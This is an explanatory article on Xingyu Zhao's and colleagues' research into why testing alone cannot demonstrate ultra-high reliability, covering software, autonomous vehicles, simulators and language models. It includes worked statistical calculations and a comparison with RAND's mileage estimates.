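# Xingyu Zhao on the statistical limits of proving ultra-high reliability in machine learning systems

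## Why can testing alone not prove ultra-high reliability?

Xingyu Zhao is a researcher in software reliability, the field that estimates how often a program will fail in use. He earned his doctorate at City, University of London, where Bev Littlewood was one of his supervisors and Lorenzo Strigini, later a frequent co-author, was an additional adviser. His papers list his affiliation as Heriot-Watt University, then Liverpool, then Warwick, and most recently both Wuhan University and Warwick.

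Zhao argues that testing alone cannot show that a system fails as rarely as the most demanding safety targets require. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (2016), he wrote that developers would have to test the software for an infeasibly long time before it could go into service. He later applied the argument to machine learning, with autonomous vehicles as his main case. The argument comes from Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), a paper about conventional software, where it is easiest to follow.

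Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use "ultra-high reliability" for a requirement so strict that the failure-free testing needed to support it is infeasible. Taken literally, this definition already means that testing alone cannot prove ultra-high reliability. The more informative result is the calculation of how far actual requirements for aircraft and nuclear reactors exceed what testing can demonstrate.

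### What the numbers measure

A failure is any event the assessor decides to count, such as a crash or a reactor failing to shut down when it should. For a system that runs continuously, like a flight controller, the natural measure is the failure rate, in failures per hour or per mile. An emergency shutdown system sits idle until something else goes wrong, so engineers measure its reliability by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand from real use. A pfd of 10⁻⁴ means one failure in 10,000 demands, on average.

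Both numbers depend on how the software is used as well as on the software itself. Two people can run the same program and see very different failure rates because one of them more often gives it inputs it handles badly. An assessor therefore has to specify an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that the system will meet in use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, distinguish operational testing, which samples its cases from that profile, from debug testing, in which testers look for faults to fix. Debug testing may improve the software a great deal, but the number of faults it finds is not an estimate of how often users will see a failure. The calculations below all concern operational testing.

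### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose the true pfd is p and each test is an independent draw from the operational profile. The software passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who wants to claim "the pfd is better than p" with confidence C keeps testing until software as bad as p would have had at most a 1 − C chance of getting that far without a failure:

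(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and solving for the smallest n gives the zero-failure formula:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence the numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is very nearly −p, so n is about 3/p. A pfd of 10⁻⁴ therefore takes about 30,000 failure-free tests, which is a lot of work but feasible, at least where engineers can simulate the demands. A pfd of 10⁻⁹ takes about 3 billion. For a system with a failure rate per hour, the same calculation gives the number of failure-free hours needed, and 3 billion hours is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand machines running continuously.

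All this assumes that the software doesn't fail during testing. If it fails and the developers repair it, the result is a new program. A bad fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule that out except another long run without failures.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, showed that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because when outcomes are correlated, software with an undesirably large pfd may still be very likely to pass a long test campaign. The figure of three billion is therefore closer to a best case than to a cautious estimate.

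The 95% is a classical confidence level. It means that software with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or worse had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is easily mistaken for the probability that this particular program is better than 10⁻⁴, which is what most people want to know. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of the pfd before seeing any results. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the results to give a posterior, the updated probabilities.

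The classical confidence that a program is reliable can differ from the probability that it is. Suppose one program in ten is flawless and the other nine have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of exactly 10⁻⁴. A flawless program always passes 30,000 tests, and each of the others passes with probability 0.05, so the classical confidence that a passing program has a pfd below 10⁻⁴ is 95%. But the share of passing programs that are flawless is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69%.

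With other priors the gap nearly vanishes. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, found that an assessor who starts from a uniform prior, with belief spread evenly over every failure probability from 0 to 1, needs almost exactly the classical amount of testing. The two counts differ by one. But a uniform prior is a strange thing to believe, because it gives the software only a one-in-a-billion chance of already meeting a 10⁻⁹ target. An assessor with any reason to trust the developers would start from a different prior. The 1993 paper is about how much that choice matters.

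### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

Littlewood and Strigini's leading example is civil aviation, where the most quoted requirement is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. They use a fleet calculation to show why such a strict target is reasonable. If 1,000 aircraft just met it, the probability of at least one such failure over 30 years would be about 0.1. (The figure works out if each aircraft flies roughly 3,300 hours a year, which gives the fleet about 10⁸ hours over the 30 years.) The system in question is also only one of many critical systems on board.

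Regulators did not apply aviation's 10⁻⁹ figure to software faults. The guidelines for certifying avionics software set no numerical target, on the ground that no available method could support one. Littlewood and Strigini thought this evasive. They argued that if the figure came from an analysis of the risk to the whole aircraft, it had to cover every cause of failure, including design faults.

Developers who try to reach the target by fixing each fault as it appears make slower and slower progress. The paper gives data from a command and control system under test. By the 40th failure, after 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th, after 74,364 units, it had risen to 1,054. Nearly twelve times the testing had produced less than a fourfold improvement. Progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving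 many faults that each cause failures very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults produced an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution.

So suppose the debugging is over and the software now runs for t₀ hours without a single failure, the best news that operational testing can bring. Littlewood and Strigini assume that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and they describe the assessor's prior for that rate with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, a and b. Loosely, a acts like a number of failures already seen and b like a number of hours already watched. After t₀ failure-free hours, b becomes b + t₀ and a stays where it was. The probability that the software then survives a further t hours is

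R(t) = [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

What should an assessor with no opinion choose for a and b? The obvious answer, to make both tiny, breaks down in exactly this case, because with zero failures the posterior is no longer a usable probability distribution. Littlewood and Strigini choose a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely, which amounts to a = 1 and b = 0. The formula becomes

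R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, the probability is one half, so an assessor without prior beliefs can say only that a program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for another thousand. To show a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours, the test must run for 10⁹ hours, about 114,000 years, without a failure. In the same year, Butler and Finelli independently reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that even 10,000 copies tested together would need 114 years to show a single failure at the reliability they considered.

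Littlewood and Strigini concede that total ignorance is unrealistic, since real assessors know something about the developers and their methods. They therefore consider a case where the required median time to failure is 10⁶ hours, but the software has been tested for only 10³ hours, without a failure. They ask what the assessor must have believed before the test to conclude that the software meets the requirement.

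The formula has many solutions. Before the test, an assessor whose prior has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2 would give the software a 0.458 chance of surviving a million hours. The thousand-hour test raises that chance to 0.5. With a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the chance starts at 0.499, so the test adds almost nothing. To conclude that this is a million-hour system, the assessor must have almost believed it before the test.

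These two priors make the point look a little stronger than it is. The same formula allows others, such as b = 1 with a just above 0.1, for which the chance of surviving a million hours starts at 0.25 and doubles if the program passes the test. But an assessor with this prior believes that the program has an even chance of failing within its first thousand hours and, if it survives them, an even chance of lasting a million more. The assessor would have to explain why the software is so unlikely to be moderately reliable. And a one-in-four chance of a million failure-free hours is still a lot to assume about a program nobody has yet run.

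### Other evidence, and its limits

Other possible sources of confidence besides testing are the developers' track record, redundancy, mathematical proof, or all of these together. Littlewood and Strigini examined these options and found that each helps, but not enough.

To assess the development record, they treat each past project as a trial that either did or did not deliver ultra-reliable software. If nothing is known about the method beforehand, the probability that the next project succeeds after n successes in n projects is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still a one in twelve chance that the new product falls short. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 98 successes in a row, and someone must already have established the ultra-high reliability of each system. The projects must also resemble one another, and nobody has a measure of resemblance for software.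 They did not know whether an automatic landing system is similar to a fly-by-wire system, and they considered their own formula optimistic.

Redundancy works well against hardware wear. Two components that fail independently, each with probability 10⁻⁴, fail together with probability 10⁻⁸. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write programs for the same job. In experiments this improved reliability, but by far less than independence would, partly because different teams make similar mistakes and partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Suppose one input in a thousand is hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs, independently of the other program, and on nothing else. Each program has a pfd of 10⁻⁴, but they fail together with probability 10⁻⁵, a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent across all inputs. An assessor could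 try to measure the overlap directly, but joint failures are rare, so measuring them takes the same infeasible amount of testing.

A proof can contain errors, though Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce that problem greatly. They worried more that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the world. A bridge builder allows for such a mismatch by making the bridge stronger than the calculations show is necessary. Software has no general equivalent, because its failures come from odd combinations of events and rarely from too much of an identifiable load.

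Bayes' theorem can combine the two kinds of evidence by using the belief that the development record supports as the prior for the test. The paper argues that the result is better than starting from ignorance, though not dramatically so. It makes this argument in words, without a worked figure, and this is its least secure part, but there is a good reason behind it. A thousand-hour test screens out software that fails every few hundred hours, but a program with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour passes 99% of the time, and the test can hardly distinguish it from one at 10⁻⁹. The test therefore does little to reduce any doubt the development record leaves about programs in that range.

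An assessor can support a claim at a given level of confidence, and the feasible combinations of claim and confidence depend on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. A nuclear protection system may in principle need only a few lines of code, whereas air traffic control runs on huge layered systems spread over many sites. Many later writers took the paper to have set a hard limit on what anyone can claim for software, often a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The paper does mention 10⁻⁴, but as the best figure that British nuclear guidelines allowed analysts to assume for safety-critical software. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied having set such a limit and called the idea of one limit for all systems absurd.

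They also acknowledged that the limits had moved since 1993, because faster and cheaper computers let engineers simulate far longer tests than anyone could run then. But doubts about the test equipment and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output was right, then start to matter more than the number of tests. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British reactor, had needed a pfd of 10⁻⁷, and the figure for its proposed successor design, the UK EPR, was 10⁻⁹.

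## What changes when the software is learned from data?

Littlewood and Strigini showed that confidence in a very demanding reliability target has to come mostly from evidence other than testing. For conventional software, much of it comes from the design. Engineers write requirements, derive a design from them and code from the design, and a reviewer can check each step against the one before it. If an aircraft must never deploy its thrust reversers in flight, the reviewer can find the lines of code that prevent it.

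Developers of a neural network choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training then sets a very large number of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. Developers of a pedestrian detector cannot write down what every pedestrian looks like, so they supply labelled pictures instead. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that a dataset only partly makes up for the missing link between requirements and code, because it is at best an incomplete description of the problem. An assessor who inspects the trained network will not learn how it handles a pedestrian unlike any in the pictures.

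The reliability of software learned from data can still be measured by its probability of failure on demand (pfd). Zhao and colleagues start from the network's generalisation error, which is how often it misclassifies inputs, including ones it never saw in training. If each possible input is weighted by its probability in the operational profile, this error equals the pfd, with misclassification counted as failure. Machine learning researchers usually estimate generalisation error from a held-out test set, and their result estimates the pfd only if the test set matches real use.

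Researchers have built tools that verify some properties of trained networks, for example that no small change to a given image will alter the label the network assigns it. Such results concern single inputs, and Zhao and colleagues consider them insufficient by themselves to justify a claim about a whole system. They therefore conclude in their 2020 study of operational testing that assessors of machine learning systems will inevitably rely more on such testing, whose limits were already known. They give 10⁻¹⁰ fatalities per mile as a plausible target for autonomous vehicles. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating that rate would take about 30 billion miles without a fatality. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads when they wrote.

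### Past miles and the current version

The zero-failure formula also applies only to a system that stays the same throughout the test, but developers update their vehicles during road testing. Retraining can change a network's behaviour anywhere, including in situations the developers did not mean to affect, so an earlier version's clean record does not automatically apply to the current one. Statisticians can reuse some of the old evidence, but only if they can justify believing that the new version is no worse.

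Zhao and colleagues accept one reason for still treating the failure rate as constant. If a simple backup without machine learning prevents almost all the harm, the vehicle's overall rate may barely change when the learned part is updated. They call this a first approximation, because a new version makes different mistakes and the backup may catch fewer of them.

Many analysts have looked instead at the trend in disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over from the automated system. Disengagements, which California requires developers to report, are far more common than serious accidents. Software reliability growth models extrapolate a program's failure rate as its developers fix it. Zhao and colleagues fitted these models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and found the forecasts useful for planning further road tests, but they argue against using the forecasts to decide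 whether a vehicle is safe.

Part of their case is that human supervisors intervene unreliably. Drivers sometimes take over when nothing dangerous is happening, because they doubt that the vehicle can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern or because the ride is uncomfortable. They also miss real dangers that happen to cause no harm. An analyst might correct for these errors if they stayed constant, but they change with the technology. As the vehicle improves, its driver is likely to trust it more and pay less attention, and so to intervene less often when it matters. The disengagement rate could then fall for reasons unrelated to safety. Treating it as a safety score also gives companies an incentive to reduce disengagements rather than danger.

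Even with a perfect record of every dangerous moment, a forecast could be wrong because improvement need not be steady. Failures could become rarer over fifty updates and then more frequent with the fifty-first, which is the version on the road. The forecasting model has no data about that version until it fails, which may take a long time. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If an update made a vehicle with that rate ten times worse, it would still drive about nine million miles, on average, before the first death. Extrapolation would be sound if developers could show that every update reduces hazardous failures. In 2020 nobody could show this, and Zhao and colleagues thought it might be infeasible.

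The trend can also be uncertain. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed 479 disengagements that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019, adjusting for the miles each company drove. Disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% a month at Pony AI. Zoox's rate was flat, though its record was short. Waymo's seemed to fall by 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied more than a simple random process would produce. After correcting for this, they could not distinguish Waymo's decline from no change. They also note that disengagement counts miss hazardous behaviour when nobody takes over, and that evidence about an AI system is no longer valid once its model changes.

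### Finding faults and measuring risk

Driving billions of ordinary miles is arguably a poor way to test a vehicle, since most miles are uneventful. The industry largely prefers to concentrate on the situations most likely to make the vehicle fail. In scenario-based testing, engineers describe a situation such as a car cutting in from the next lane, vary the speeds, distances and weather, and run the resulting cases in a simulator, on a test track or on the road.

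Used this way, scenario-based testing is mostly debug testing. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) compares debug testing to driving lessons, in which the instructor makes a learner repeat difficult manoeuvres. Operational testing is more like the driving test, in which the examiner tries to judge how the learner drives now.

Finding more faults also does not always improve reliability more. In a study of nine large IBM software products, Adams found that many faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. (Zhao puts their share at about a third, while his 2025 paper with colleagues puts it at over 60%.) Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures per year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much.

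In their 2025 paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues object that engineers have no sound rule for when to stop. They may stop once their tests have covered enough of a catalogue of scenarios, but covering even the whole catalogue does not yield a probability of crashing. The paper proposes to measure the probability of failure per scenario (pfs), the chance that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it will meet in use. The assessor must specify whether "failure" means a crash, a near miss or something else. If scenarios fall into types, then

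pfs = sum over all types of (share of real scenarios × probability of failure in that type)

Suppose cut-ins make up 1% of scenarios, and the vehicle fails in one in 1,000 of them and one in 100,000 of the others. The pfs is then 0.01 × 10⁻³ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁵, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and cut-ins account for half of it. Testing cut-ins heavily is a sensible way to learn about that half. Engineers can test hard cases far more often than they occur and reweight the results, provided they know the real frequencies and leave out no type of scenario.

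The same formula shows that this saving is limited. To show that the pfs is below 10⁻⁸, engineers must also show that the vehicle fails in no more than about one in 100 million of the ordinary scenarios that make up the other 99%. That takes about 300 million failure-free tests, unless they know where in ordinary driving the failures occur.

Scenario-based testing might still make a vehicle safer than the same number of random tests would. Zhao and colleagues compare the two with proof-of-concept models, in which mile-based testing amounts to drawing scenarios at random from real use. The vehicle has a single fault that makes it fail in a fraction q of real scenarios, and engineers who find the fault repair it perfectly. After t random tests, the chance that nobody has found it is (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected pfs is

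q(1 − q)ᵗ

Suppose instead that engineers choose the scenarios, and that each test finds the fault with the same probability d. The expected pfs is then q(1 − d)ᵗ, and scenario-based testing does better exactly when d is larger than q, meaning that the chosen scenarios hit the fault more often than ordinary driving would. This is not guaranteed.

The paper also considers a fault confined to one type of scenario, with the test budget split equally among all types. As an illustration, suppose there are 100 types and 10,000 tests, so each type gets 100 tests, and the fault makes the system fail in 1% of the scenarios of its type.

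| Share of real scenarios belonging to the affected type | Failures in use | Chance that random tests miss the fault | Chance that the equal split misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 scenarios | 90% | 37% |
| 20% | 1 in 500 scenarios | 2 in a billion | 37% |

The equal split does better than random testing when the affected type's share is below one in 100, and worse when it is above. The equal split is just as likely to miss a fault that causes one failure in every 500 scenarios as a fault that causes one in every 100,000. Random testing almost never misses the more harmful fault, because the tests trigger it often.

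Engineers who know how often each type occurs can give the common types more tests instead of splitting the tests equally, though this makes the method more like random sampling. The models also simplify by assuming a single fault and a perfect repair. They are enough to refute the idea that scenario-based testing is always better, but they don't show which method is better for a particular vehicle. Even where scenario-based testing is better, it makes the vehicle safer without yet providing an estimate of how safe it is.

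### The limits of simulation

Simulators make it easy to run many scenarios, but they add their own error. Zhao and colleagues split the gap between a simulated failure estimate and a real one into three parts: chance variation in the simulated sample, chance variation in the road sample, and the simulator's bias. Running more simulations reduces only the first. They therefore propose a check, Risk Estimation Fidelity, which a simulator passes if its estimate lies within a stated distance of the real one with a stated confidence.

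In the paper's invented example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The engineers want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but they get only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises this to 91%, and the simulator meets the requirement only after they improve it. They then run 50,000 simulations and estimate the near-miss rate at 2.83%, give or take about 0.15 points. That margin applies only inside the simulator. The tolerance between simulator and road is still two points, about 70% of the estimated rate.

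Near misses happen often enough to compare their rates in simulation and on the road, but fatal crashes are too rare for this. A sample of 500 road scenarios would almost certainly contain no fatal crash, so any simulator that also produced none would match it perfectly, whether or not it was realistic. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate simulator can pass this comparison when the road sample is small. To trust the simulator for rare failures, an assessor would also need evidence about its physical models and how its developers built it. Simulation reduces the cost of testing, but the assessor also needs a prior belief about the simulator.

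### Language models and their users

Language models fail at ordinary tasks far more often than vehicles have fatal crashes, so their failures are easier to count. The operational profile is harder to specify, because people use the same model for very different things. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo, Zhao and colleagues define a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure, when the tasks come from a stated operational profile.

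The HIP-LLM method starts from the number of tasks the model got right in each of several narrow areas, such as basic Python programming. Areas within one field share a prior, so results in one kind of coding also inform the estimate for another. The method then averages the estimates across areas, weighting each by how often users bring that kind of task. Because assessors can seldom justify one exact prior, the method repeats the calculation over a range of priors and reports bounds on the result.

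The weights given to different kinds of task can change the estimated success rate a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions at high-school level. These scores imply a success rate of 87% for a user whose tasks are 90% like BoolQ and 10% like RACE-H, and 59% for a user with the reverse proportions. The chance of completing ten tasks in a row is about 26% for the first user and 0.5% for the second. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same sets, so its success rate would fall only from 89% to 85%.

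Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assumed these mixes of tasks rather than measuring them. They also ran each task in a fresh session to keep the results independent, so the method does not cover agents that carry memory from one task to the next. GPT-4o's score of 55.2% is somewhat suspect, since the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 82% on the same questions and they rank GPT-4o above it in their discussion. But the effect of the mix does not depend on that score, because it arises for any model that is much better at some tasks than at others.

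In his November 2026 paper, Zhao argues that a language model has no single reliability. An assessor can only estimate how often a specified population of users will experience a specified failure with a fixed version of the service. Users differ in what they ask for, how they word the same request, and what they count as a failure. To show how much wording can matter, Zhao cites a finding by Sclar and colleagues that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, varied by up to 76 percentage points across prompt formats with the same meaning. The service includes the system prompt, retrieved documents and filters as well as the model, and changing any of them can invalidate earlier evidence.

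Zhao's example is a customer-support assistant that answers questions about billing disputes. The company accepts a version only if it has 95% confidence that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. Serious failures include materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account information and a false report that the dispute is resolved. The threshold is hypothetical, but it is far less strict than the requirements for aircraft. The zero-failure formula gives ln(0.05)/ln(0.975) = 118.3, so 119 independent conversations without a serious failure are enough. By the same formula, a vehicle needs about 275 million fatality-free miles to show that it matches human drivers, and a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour needs about 3 billion failure-free hours. Testing alone can support a useful claim about the assistant because it does not require ultra-high reliability.

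The 119 conversations are a minimum. An assistant that fails seriously in 1.8% of conversations meets the requirement but has only about a 12% chance of completing 119 without a serious failure. A realistic test would allow some failures and include more conversations. The conversations must also represent the company's own customers, and the human or model judging them must detect serious failures. Zhao also warns that 2,000 responses may provide much less information than 2,000 independent trials if the responses share customers, incidents or retrieved documents.

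Zhao separates reliability from safety and security. Reliability is whether the service does what its users require under stated conditions, safety is freedom from intolerable harm, and security is protection against threats, including deliberate attacks. An assistant that often makes harmless mistakes is unreliable but not dangerous. Meeting the 2.5% bound may still leave an assistant unsafe if one of its rare failures is serious enough. Operational testing is especially weak evidence of security, because attackers do not draw their requests from the operational profile. Someone who finds a wording that makes the assistant disclose another customer's account can use it repeatedly, even if ordinary customers would rarely type it.

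## How do Zhao's mileage calculations differ from RAND's?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues use the same benchmark and the same simple model, in which every mile carries the same small, independent chance of a death. But they also account for what the assessor believed before the test, and their answers range from a quarter of RAND's mileage to sixteen times as much.

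### RAND's three questions

Kalra and Paddock first calculate that vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no worse than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Any real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so the other two calculations allow for deaths. If a vehicle's death rate is close to the human one, estimating it to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, over which testers would observe about 96 deaths. Showing that a vehicle is safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles if its true rate is 20% lower. Even then the test has only a 50% chance of succeeding, because a safer vehicle can have an unlucky run. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or 215 billion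 if the vehicle is only 5% safer.

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so claims about them need far fewer miles:

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
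| Show a 20% safer vehicle to be safer, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock considered even these figures optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that the human death rate is fixed and exactly known. That rate had been 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

### What Waymo's miles can support

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's 55 test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, just short of RAND's 275 million. Over that distance, a fleet with the human fatality rate would average about three deaths and have about a 5% chance of none.

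Waymo's main comparison groups crashes with a death or a serious injury together. Its vehicles had 95% fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. This is good evidence that Waymo's vehicles are involved in fewer serious crashes on the roads they use, but three crashes are too few to estimate a fatality rate.

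An assessor also cannot simply put the 271 million miles into RAND's formula. The human rate of 1.09 covers every kind of American road, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the vehicles drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Many software versions contributed to the total. Waymo also gathered the miles by running a taxi service, so it did not have them when it decided to launch one. Showing a 20% improvement in the fatality rate would take about 18 times as many miles.

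The assessor must also decide which deaths count as failures. In August 2026, after the period these figures cover, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault. If one death in a fleet's record counts as a failure, the classical requirement for matching the human rate rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

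### Counting prior belief

RAND's 95% is a classical confidence level. Zhao and colleagues instead want the probability that this particular vehicle meets the claim, and calculating it requires a prior. A complete prior contains far more detail than anyone has evidence for, and when the test produces few or no deaths, the result can depend on the details that were assumed without evidence.

Conservative Bayesian Inference (CBI) requires the assessor to state only the beliefs they can justify. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the assessor uses whichever gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim. Bishop and colleagues introduced the method in 2011 for conventional software. Zhao and colleagues extended it in 2019 to tests in which failures occur, and applied it to vehicles.

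Zhao's calculations use two beliefs about the fatality rate. The first is that the rate is at or below an engineering goal ε with probability θ. The second is that the rate cannot be lower than some tiny floor, because a tyre can burst on a motorway even if the software is perfect. The claim to be tested is that the rate is no higher than p, a looser limit than ε.

If the vehicle drives n miles without a death, the worst prior allows only two possible rates. It puts probability θ on exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. Any probability between ε and p would count in favour of the claim, so the worst prior puts none there. A vehicle much better than ε would be more likely to survive the test, which would make a clean record stronger evidence for the claim, so in the worst case the vehicle only just meets the goal. A vehicle much worse than p would probably have killed someone during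 the test, so in the worst case a bad vehicle only just misses the claim. The lowest possible confidence in the claim is therefore

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that the assessor's stated beliefs need only leave open the possibility that a vehicle must have one of two exact fatality rates. The assessor need not believe this, and hardly anyone would.

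The arithmetic is easier in odds. A clean run of n miles multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by [(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]ⁿ, so

n = ln(required odds / prior odds) / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]

In Zhao and colleagues' main example, the claim is the human rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, and the developers aim to be a hundred times safer, so ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. An assessor who is 90% confident that they have succeeded starts with odds of 9:1 and needs odds of 19:1 to reach 95% confidence in the claim. The numerator is ln(19/9), or 0.747, and the denominator is about 1.08 × 10⁻⁸, so the required distance is 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure.

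The test adds little, moving the odds only from 9:1 to 19:1, because a vehicle with exactly the human fatality rate would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death. As in Littlewood and Strigini's examples, most of the confidence was there before the test. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the goal has odds of 1:9, and the test must multiply them by 171 to reach 19:1. That takes 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure.

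The two methods require the same mileage when θ is about 0.49, a figure that Zhao and colleagues do not give but that follows from their formula. A conservative assessor who starts from roughly even odds would therefore require RAND's 275 million miles. After the same 275 million miles without a fatality, an assessor who started at 90% confidence would be 99.4% confident, while one who started at 10% would be only 68% confident.

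Under CBI, no mileage can support a claim stricter than ε. The assessor has said only that the rate is probably at or below ε, not how far below. The rate could therefore be exactly ε, which would make any stricter claim false however long the vehicle drives safely. Claims slightly weaker than ε can be supported, but they need a great many miles. With 90% prior confidence, a claim 10% above ε takes about 69 billion miles by CBI and 25 billion by RAND's method. CBI needs fewer miles than RAND's method only if the claim is at least about a third above ε.

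Both methods become practical when the target is modest. Zhao and colleagues give the example of vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, where the goal is one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim is one in 1,000. With 90% prior confidence, CBI requires about 830 failure-free miles, while RAND's method requires about 3,000.

### After a fatality

The comparison reverses when deaths occur during testing. Assuming 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' table gives 4.97 × 10⁹ miles for RAND's method and 7.89 × 10¹⁰ miles, about sixteen times as many, for CBI with 90% prior confidence. However, the two figures are for testing different claims.

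RAND's 5 billion miles is the distance needed to show that the fatality rate is below the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, assuming the true rate is 8.72 × 10⁻⁹. The CBI row is for a stricter claim, that the rate is below 8.72 × 10⁻⁹. Trying to show this for RAND's hypothetical vehicle would be hopeless, because its true rate is exactly 8.72 × 10⁻⁹. The table's comparison for a single death has the same mismatch. The following figures compare the two methods on the same claims. They are calculated from the papers' formulas, and only three of them (275 million, 69 million and 79 billion) appear in the papers.

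| Claim (deaths per mile) | Deaths during the test | Classical method | CBI, θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 275 million | 69 million |
| Below 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 435 million | 1.6 billion |
| Below 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 43 | 5.1 billion | 64 billion |
| Below 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ | 43 | 6.4 billion | 79 billion |

On equal terms, Zhao's required mileage after 43 deaths is about twelve times RAND's. Most of the difference comes from the floor on the fatality rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. The floor has no effect while nobody has died. Once there are enough deaths, the worst prior moves its 90% probability from ε down to the floor, because a vehicle that safe would almost never kill anyone, so each death counts as heavily as possible against it. With the claim at 8.72 × 10⁻⁹, one death divides the odds that the vehicle meets it by 8.72 million, and the vehicle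 needs about 1.8 billion miles without a death to recover. For 43 deaths, the total is 79 billion miles.

The result depends heavily on the floor, which is hard to determine. If it were 10⁻¹², the requirement would fall from 79 billion miles to about 45 billion. Zhao and colleagues defend the large figure on public safety grounds, since it avoids optimistic assumptions hidden in the prior. That defense is reasonable, but an assessor who could justify a third belief, about how safe a vehicle is likely to be if it meets its goal, might need far fewer miles.

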